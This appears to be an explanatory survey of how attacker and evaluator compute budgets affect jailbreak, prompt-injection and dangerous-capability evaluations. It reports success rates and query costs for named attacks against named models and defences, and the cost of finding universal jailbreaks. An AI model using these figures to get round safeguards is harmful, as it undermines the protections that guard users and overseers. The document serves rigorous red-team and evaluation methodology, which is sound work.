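An attacker can also gain by studying the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of ready-made attacks to 96% when the attacker could adapt.

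The budgets were modest. An automated search got up to 800 queries per scenario, and a trained attacker model got 32 sessions of five attempts each. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

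Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much compute it would take. But one of the defences, MELON, runs the model twice and compares the results, so it roughly doubles the defender's compute. Their data on it give a rough exchange rate:

| Target | Search success without and with MELON | Median queries to first success, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100%, 89% | 13, 20 |
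| GPT-5 Mini | 75%, 71% | 58, 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 95% | 14, 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96%, 84% | 37, 77 |

For two of the targets, doubling the defender's compute about doubled the number of queries the attacker needed, which is close to parity. The medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the defender's gain. Even so, the attacker typically needed no more than 110 queries. At parity, a company that wanted to make attackers of GPT-5 Mini need 100,000 queries would have to run the model well over a thousand times per answer.

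Knowing how the defence worked also raised the search's success rate against Llama with MELON from 76% to 95%. A red team that tests a defence without reading its documentation may need far more compute to get the same result, or may never get it.

### Do the older trends hold in 2026?

Attackers still gain steadily from more compute. Wallace and colleagues found that success rates rose clearly with the number of calls to the target, both for an attacker that only sampled new prompts and for one that planned and revised its attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' attacks on Gemini 4 Argon also succeeded more often with more calls.

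The benefit of longer reasoning looks smaller on at least one recent model. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, planted instructions in material that GPT-5.6-Terra read while working as an agent:

| Reasoning effort | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

If success keeps rising at the same rate with each tenfold increase in attempts, an attacker would need about 15 attempts against a model at high effort to match the success of ten at low effort. Zaremba and colleagues saw success fall to zero in many tests, but their web-page attacks were much simpler than those of Yin's team, which used an attacker model trained for the task. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports results more favourable to reasoning.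 Most of the nine reasoning models it tested held up better under repeated pressure than ordinary chat models did, although all nine had weaknesses. Because the study compared different models, training may explain the difference as well as reasoning does.

Nobody seems to have published a plot like Howe's for a current frontier model, so it's unclear whether the slope for adversarial training is still below 1. After training against GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 withstood old attacks written by humans. But Yin and colleagues' attacker model, with only 4 billion parameters, still succeeded within ten attempts in 45% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra and 93.8% against GPT-5.6-Luna.

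The attacker's success depended heavily on how it was trained. Training it directly against either version gave a 0% success rate, because it never had a success to learn from. Training it in stages, starting with easier targets, produced the 45% success rate. More compute would probably not have helped the direct method, and a red team that relied on that method would have reported that the model was very robust. The attacker trained in stages also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained on. Attackers can therefore spread the compute for training over many targets, much as a developer spreads the compute for adversarial training over many answers.

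## Which unit of cost allows a fair comparison between attacks and between models?

Howe and colleagues measured attacks in FLOPs, Nasr and colleagues in queries, and Zaremba and colleagues in attempts or prompt length. Their results can't be compared without a common unit. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose an attack's total compute, and He and colleagues propose the number of calls to the target. The choice of unit can change which attack or model ranks higher.

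### Counting FLOPs

Suppose one model writes a defamatory article on the first request, and another writes it only on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring effort as well as success. They chose FLOPs because an attack uses the same number on any hardware, and because FLOPs can measure both attacks that make calculations with the target's parameters and attacks that only send it messages.

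Their *risk-compute curve* plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average compute per request, as the query limit rises from 0 to 10. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests use little compute. Two numbers summarise the curve:

- *Compute to 50% risk* is the average compute per request at the lowest query limit where at least half the requests have succeeded. If the attack never gets that far, the value is infinite.
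- *Average efficiency* is supposed to be the risk an attacker gains per unit of compute. (The formula as printed gives the curve's average height instead, so the first number is easier to interpret.)

The tests covered ten models and used 200 harmful requests. One set of models came from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk in TFLOPs, or trillions of floating-point operations.

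| Stage of training | Template attack | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 52.4 | never reached | never reached |
| After training on preferred answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

The first stage of fine-tuning made the model much harder to break, and the later stages undid part of that. Plain success rates rank the stages in the same order. Within ten tries, the template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third.

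Extra safety training had mixed effects too. A version of Qwen3-4B with this training took more compute to break with templates (24.5 TFLOPs instead of 21.2) and with PAIR (44.8 instead of 31.3). But GCG, which never reached 50% risk against the ordinary version, reached it against the safety-trained version with 189 TFLOPs. The safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's odd strings don't resemble. In the safety-trained version, the compute needed to reach 50% risk also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least.

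Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret. Going from half a billion to 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models took 20 times as much compute to break with GCG and 2.8 times as much with templates. But each GCG step runs the target model over a hundred times, and each run takes about 14 times as much compute on the larger model as on the smaller one. The paper's formulas imply that GCG needed roughly one step against the smallest model and two against the largest. Most of the twentyfold increase therefore comes from the model's size rather than better resistance. The larger model did resist somewhat better, since GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

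The scorer's compute also distorts the totals. Breaking the smallest model with templates took 8.2 TFLOPs, but that model uses at most about 0.3 TFLOPs to write a reply. Nearly all the rest must come from the scorer, which has 8 billion parameters. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer by reading it doesn't need that compute.

### Counting target calls

He and colleagues object that outsiders can't calculate the FLOPs of a closed model, because its developer doesn't reveal enough about it. Calls to the target model are easy to count, and every attack through a chat window or programming interface has to make them.

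The study covered 11 published attacks. DeepInception, CipherChat and CodeAttack use fixed templates, and Best-of-N sends random variations. The other seven, including PAIR and TAP, use an attacker model. In the main tests, all seven used the same small Qwen model. Each attack could make up to 100 target calls per request, and refusals, blocked messages and warm-up calls all counted toward that limit.

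The template attacks ran out of templates after five or eight calls. The table shows the other eight attacks' success rates on 100 requests, averaged over five targets from a small Llama model to GPT-4o:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
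| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Best-of-N, which has no attacker model, ends up second. CodeAttack reached 91.2% with at most eight calls. Every attack in the table except ReNeLLM scored lower than that with 100 calls. Some of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

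The ranking also depends on the targets. ReNeLLM (35.3%) and TAP (35.0%) were nearly tied against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Best-of-N reached only 7%. This comparison used 20 calls and a different scorer.

An attack that needs few target calls may need many attacker calls. To succeed on 60% of requests against the small Llama model, ReNeLLM needed one target call but an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. Neither of ReNeLLM's counts includes the filter it runs after every rewrite.

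He and colleagues acknowledge that the number of calls to the target model doesn't capture tokens, prices or the work of writing templates by hand. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that FLOP counts also leave out the work of creating ready-made jailbreaks.

Because extra calls make an attack easier to notice, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, lower the score of attacks that need them. A success after K additional calls, out of a maximum of N, earns

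1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

instead of 1. This isn't a good way to compare attacks, because N was 250 for GCG and 20 for PAIR. A success at step 20 loses about a fifth of its value under PAIR and almost nothing under GCG. PAIR also used all 20 steps every time, so the formula simply cut its success rates by a fifth (from 60% to 48% on one model). And GCG's steps run on the attacker's own copy of the target, where no company is watching. The number of calls and the success rate are more informative as separate figures, at least until somebody measures how often a company actually detects an attack.

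### An example where the two units disagree

Suppose a target uses 20 TFLOPs to read a prompt and answer it. In attack A, an attacker model of the same size writes 19 drafts for each target call and sends the best one, so each call takes 400 TFLOPs in total. Attack B changes the prompt at random, which takes practically no compute. Each call succeeds independently, with a probability of 10% for A and 2% for B.

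| Budget per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 target calls | 88% | 33% |
| 2,000 TFLOPs | 41% (5 calls) | 87% (100 calls) |

Attack A does better than attack B when both get the same number of target calls, but worse when both get the same number of FLOPs. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average amount used per request by the success rate to get the expected amount needed for one success. By that measure, A needs 10 target calls or 4,000 TFLOPs per success, while B needs 50 target calls or 1,000 TFLOPs.

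Both results are correct, but which one matters depends on how the target is deployed. If the target runs on a company's servers and the company closes suspicious accounts after about 20 messages, A is the greater danger. If people can download the target and run it themselves, nobody counts their calls, and B is the greater danger because it does more with the same hardware.

A scorer that used 20 TFLOPs per call would hardly affect A, but it would halve the number of calls B could make with 2,000 TFLOPs and lower B's success rate to 64%.

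For comparisons between hosted models, target calls are usually the better unit, since a model gains nothing from its size alone. But attackers pay for access to hosted models, and prices differ, so money is a useful third unit. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Leaderboard* what it costs to find a "universal" jailbreak, defined as one that works more than 75% of the time in at least one area, such as biological weapons or hacking. They combined known techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks and tried them on four models. Finding a universal one cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost for those two at $14,000 or more.

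These prices depend on the search method. Against Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the 500 that experts chose. At the same price per combination, the expert search would cost about a twelfth as much per universal jailbreak, not counting the experts' pay.

### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a common unit of cost, two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both estimates are accurate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* illustrates the problem with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three, the figures don't show that the new drug is better, because they measure survival over different periods.

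Comparisons often fail the first condition because the attacks get different numbers of attempts. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation got 392 answers to each request, eight from each of 49 settings of the target, and kept the most promising, while GCG got one answer. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

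Repeating a harmful request can work well even without a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that 83% of plain harmful requests succeeded at least once when each was sent to Llama 2 7B 50 times with more random sampling. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different scorer. A new attack should therefore have to beat simple repetition with the same number of target calls.

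Errors by the scorer can make equally safe models look different. As Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, points out, almost every paper on jailbreaks relies on an automated scorer. For a single attempt per request,

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where h is the share of real successes that the scorer recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 50% for two models. If h is 76% and f is 16% on the first model's answers, the measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% on the second model's answers, it is 60%. The scorer is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In one real case, a scorer based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT scorer gave 64% and 36%.

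A larger budget makes false successes more likely. If a scorer wrongly accepts 1% of failures, independently each time, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on 63% of requests within 100 calls. Testers who use large budgets should recheck apparent successes, preferably by hand.

The choice of requests can also make a comparison meaningless. In one set that supposedly violated OpenAI's policy on political activities, only one request in ten clearly did. Other sets contain harder requests for some types of harm than for others, and nobody calibrates them for difficulty. That makes the fivefold difference between harassment and cybercrime in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues harder to interpret, because the cybercrime requests may have been milder. Their comparisons of a model before and after training don't have this problem, since the requests stayed the same.

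### The order of attempts

Two red teams can have the same attacks, the same requests and the same number of attempts and still get very different results. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) takes a library of 30 attacks and allows five attempts on each of 100 requests. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded:

| Target | Attacks with the best record first | Random order |
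|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 19% |

Against GPT-5.2, the order of the attacks made more difference than most defences. A different random order might have given somewhat better or worse results, but few of the 30 attacks work well on that model, so a red team that doesn't know which to try first will probably waste most of its five attempts.

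Gathering this knowledge also takes attempts, though. The attacks' record came from 50 other requests, and trying 30 attacks on 50 requests takes at least 1,500 attempts, while the test itself allowed no more than 500. A report that gave the budget as "five attempts per request" would leave out most of the attempts.

An old record can also make a defence look better than it is. When the researchers put the LlamaGuard filter around GPT-5.2, the success rate with the old order fell from 77% to 19%. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. With the same five attempts, a scheduler that used a language model's advice and learned from earlier requests reached 34.6%, down from 79.8% without the filter, so the filter still helped a lot.

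Choosing the order of attacks also takes compute. Without the filter, asking a language model to rank the attacks for each request raised the success rate from 77% to 79%. The ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request, more than three times as many as the attacks themselves used, although around 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache. When there was no record to draw on, the same kind of advice helped much more, raising the success rate from 19% to 55%.

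### What to report

A report that compares attacks or models should show success rates at several budgets, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 target calls. For a model that people can download, it should also show them against FLOPs. Readers can then find the budget that fits their own situation, and they can see whether the curves cross. The report should also state:

- the exact version of the target, with its settings and filters
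- the requests, and what counts as a success
- the scorer, with its error rates for each target and each type of attack
- attacker calls and tokens per request, with the scorer's compute listed separately
- anything the red team prepared or learned beforehand, such as templates or records of earlier attacks
- the order of the attempts, and the rule for stopping
- the success rate of simply repeating the request, at the same budgets

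Developers already publish some figures of this kind. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts, by setting, and with or without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Nobody could have calculated the 78.6% from the single-attempt rate, because if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed.

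## How much compute should the model under test be allowed to use?

The budgets compared so far were mostly the attacker's. A capability test has no attacker, and the budget that matters most is the target's own. Testers usually cap the tokens, steps or hours a model may use on each task, because long runs cost money and equal caps make models easier to compare. But a model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that had no idea what to do. If the task is to break into a company's network, that zero makes the model look safer than it is, and someone with a larger budget may later get the same model to finish the job. (In a safeguard test, a tight cap can have the opposite effect, since longer reasoning sometimes helps a target resist.)

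The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this problem through much of 2026. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, describes tests AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Until late 2025, models tended to get stuck early in a hard task, so testers lost little by stopping them. Newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, and 8% would be five or six tasks in a suite of about 70.

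### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can give the model 50 million tokens *serially*, in one long run where it explores and corrects its mistakes, or in *parallel*, in ten separate runs of 5 million. If a task takes at least 20 million tokens, none of the short runs can finish it. If a task takes only 2 million tokens but each run has an 80% chance of failing, at least one of the ten short runs will solve it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

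*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared the two approaches for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The limit was 5 to 30 million tokens per task, depending on the benchmark. Models could submit any number of answers, and when a run grew too long for the model's context window, a summary replaced older text.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten runs, same total |
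|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench (jobs at a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, which assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. A hacker usually can, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but a patient given ten different pieces of medical advice may not know which to follow.

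On the last three benchmarks, the ten short runs did better than one long run only near the largest budgets. At smaller budgets, each short run ended before it could make much progress. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer runs with fresh starts on an Elo scale, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Independent tries gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, since the best of ten times as many tries wins with odds of ten to one. Agents kept improving over the whole range, but eventually a longer session gained less than fresh tries would have. The paper uses the last point where the two rates of gain cross to choose the number and length of sessions.

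Even with a generous total budget, a test can understate a model's ability if the testers choose a poor way to spend it. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an older Claude model on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 80% of them through independent tries and 58% as an agent that revised its work after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% through independent tries and 93% as an agent.

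### When is a score only a lower bound?

AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends that evaluators report a curve of success against tokens instead of one number. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound, and OpenAI also advises treating it as one. One number is nearly enough if the curve has been flat for a while.

McFadyen and colleagues check for this by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

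growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million, growth is 1.5 / log₁₀(2), or about 5 points, so the curve is still rising. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were all six tested on TerminalBench at 10 million.

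The check is unreliable on small benchmarks because a single lucky run can make a plateau look like a rising curve. The FrontierMath set had 12 tasks, with five runs of each per condition. One late success among those 60 runs adds 1.7 points to the score, which comes to 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

The left end of such a curve may be misleading too. McFadyen and colleagues take the score at, say, 2 million tokens from a much longer run, using what the model had achieved by that point. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, warns in a July note on capability metrics that this isn't always the same as giving the model only 2 million tokens. A model that knows its budget is small may plan differently and get more done. The curves could then exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget, though METR says the size of the effect is unclear.

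### Time horizons

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task at which it succeeds at some stated rate. Length here means how long a human expert would need, not how long the agent works. To find the horizon, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an S-shaped curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks. A simple version of the curve is

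P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and s is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

A token cap distorts this measure because longer tasks take more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a human takes to do the task. AISI's rough orders of magnitude are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

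If an agent needs 3 million tokens for every hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million prevents it from finishing any task longer than 50 minutes, however capable it is. A cap of 50 million lets it attempt tasks of up to almost 17 hours. Both caps allow a full attempt at the short tasks, so the smaller one removes only the successes that would have shown a long time horizon.

AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon of current frontier models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a separate study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens, according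 to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The token cap also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon grows about sixfold in a year. If that trend were 60% steeper on the usual logarithmic plot, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year.

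The direction of these results is better supported than the exact figures. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours is probably beyond what AISI measured. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at that budget, or with the idea that an hour of human work takes millions of tokens. AISI does say that tasks may require fewer tokens as models improve.

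AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap for some purposes. It explained in May that without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons. In July, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in a comparison of open and closed models. The cap is reasonable for ranking models or following a trend, as long as nobody assumes the result is the most a model can do.

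### Do newer models gain more?

AISI reports that newer models turn extra compute into larger gains than older ones did. If so, a cap that was adequate for last year's model will hide more of this year's. McFadyen and colleagues looked at where the improvement came from by separating three things:

- reach, the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs
- reliability, how often it solves the tasks within its reach
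- efficiency, how few tokens it needs for them

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability improved on five. Efficiency improved on four, but less consistently. Newer models mostly improved by getting further with a large budget, rather than by finishing the same work with a smaller one.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* partly conflicts with this. It finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Both can be true if newer models improve at about the same rate per token but keep improving for longer. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

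Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising spending on tokens. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they may also use more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Only the second makes a model less economical. A compute cap that stays fixed while tasks get longer will cause failures in either case.

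### Where extra compute does little

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rose beyond the largest budget that testers typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
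| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are compatible with AISI's July post, which reports an improvement of about 25% on software engineering. That improvement is measured from 1 million tokens, near the low end of what testers use, while the gains in the table are measured from the high end. Some software tests already give models about as many tokens as they can use.

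On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the small budget that testers normally allow. In a medical conversation, the model gets no feedback on whether its advice was good. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work by running a program or trying out an exploit. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this, since extra compute raised scores by 15.5 points when researchers told models whether each answer was right, compared with 8.3 when they didn't.

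Longer runs can even make answers worse, which the curves don't show because they use the best answer so far. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A flat curve on medical questions is weak evidence that a tight compute cap is safe for medical or biological risks in general. Ten parallel runs raised the HealthBench result from 50% to 78%, so a user who could pick out the best reply would get much better answers from the same model. Different tools might also let the model check its answers.

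### What a large budget costs

One long run is fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,600. But the cost depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token test on a simulated network as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Under the same token cap, one model can therefore cost about 70 times as much to run as another.

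Costs rise quickly because each doubling of the token budget in AISI's cyber tests raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. At the same price per token, each run would cost about $250.

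Both time and money limit testing. In *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) points out that if a model can work for months, the only sure way to learn what it does after a month is to run it for a month. Brown also suggests that something a model can do for $1 million today might cost $100 next year. An expensive test can therefore show what models may soon do for much less money.

AISI and Irregular propose choosing a budget by its *cost per success*, the same measure that *TRACE* applies to attacks. This figure is high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already failed. The measure is a good estimate of what an attack would cost, but the budget that minimizes it can be too small for a safety test. If 20% of runs succeed with 5 million tokens and 30% with 10 million, each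 success takes an average of 25 million tokens at the smaller budget and about 33 million at the larger one. The measure therefore favors the smaller budget, which may miss tasks that take at least 10 million tokens to solve.

Repeating tasks fewer times can free compute for longer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that repeats a task only until the estimate of the model's success rate is precise or stable enough. It requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, since the test may be meant to find such rare successes. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97% without affecting the scores. Those benchmarks included mathematics problems and science questions, which are easy to repeat many times. The saving would probably be smaller for a test that repeats each long task only five times.

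### The minimum informative budget

AISI is working on what it calls *minimum informative budgets*. It plans to find them by checking whether more compute still extends a model's reach, but it doesn't seem to have published a threshold or a full procedure yet. A second technical paper, on breaking the curves into their parts, was still forthcoming in July.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 70 tasks with 10 million tokens, 46 with 20 million, and 48 with either 40 million or 80 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 40 million tokens, because doubling it doesn't raise the score. A score at 10 million would understate the model's ability, and testers could skip the runs at 80 million next time.

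But they had to give each run 80 million tokens to learn that 40 million was enough. The 40 million figure also applies only to that model, those tasks and those tools, and a newer model might keep improving past it. AISI hopes to forecast high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets, which would help with both problems. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot could overestimate those results, however, because *When Agents Slow Down* found that gains eventually fall below such a line.

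To support a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, a budget that reaches the plateau, where more compute stops increasing the number of tasks solved, is much better than a customary cap. If the testers don't have enough compute to reach the plateau, they should report the result as a lower bound and say how fast the curve was still rising. If the curve does flatten, they need to check why. The model may have stopped at 48 of 70 tasks because it couldn't solve the rest, or at 70 of 70 because no tasks were left.

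### When the tasks run out

METR faced this second situation with Claude Mythos 5. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. But METR couldn't establish an upper bound, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to get one from capability tests alone.

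METR's summary doesn't give a token budget, but a larger one would hardly have helped set an upper bound on the model's abilities. More tokens can turn failures into successes, which raises the lower bound, but an upper bound requires tasks that the model still fails with plenty of compute. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects at the frontier. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on some extra information from Anthropic, and said a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information.

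The shortage of hard tasks had been visible for months. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take eight hours or longer, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval that reaches 60 hours. Since May, METR has labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

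AISI has built harder tests, but newer models are starting to solve those too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no way in planted by its designers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The two newer models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every run they completed.

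## What can a limited number of test queries say about a large deployment?

People send language models billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test has hundreds or thousands. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen many times after release. How rare a failure the test can detect depends on how many queries the testers sent and where they got them.

### The rule of three

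Suppose testers send n independent queries, drawn at random from the same mix that users will send, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n queries finds no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At any higher rate, a test of this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials without a failure needed for each bound: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

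After 10,000 queries with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million queries with no failures. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of queries, so reaching one in a million takes about 4.7 million queries.

Red teams' test sets are much smaller than that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model would get through a test without any failures:

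| True failure rate | 520 queries | 2,100 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Passing every AdvBench prompt is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a model that fails once in 1,000 queries would still pass them all more often than not.

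### What counts as one trial

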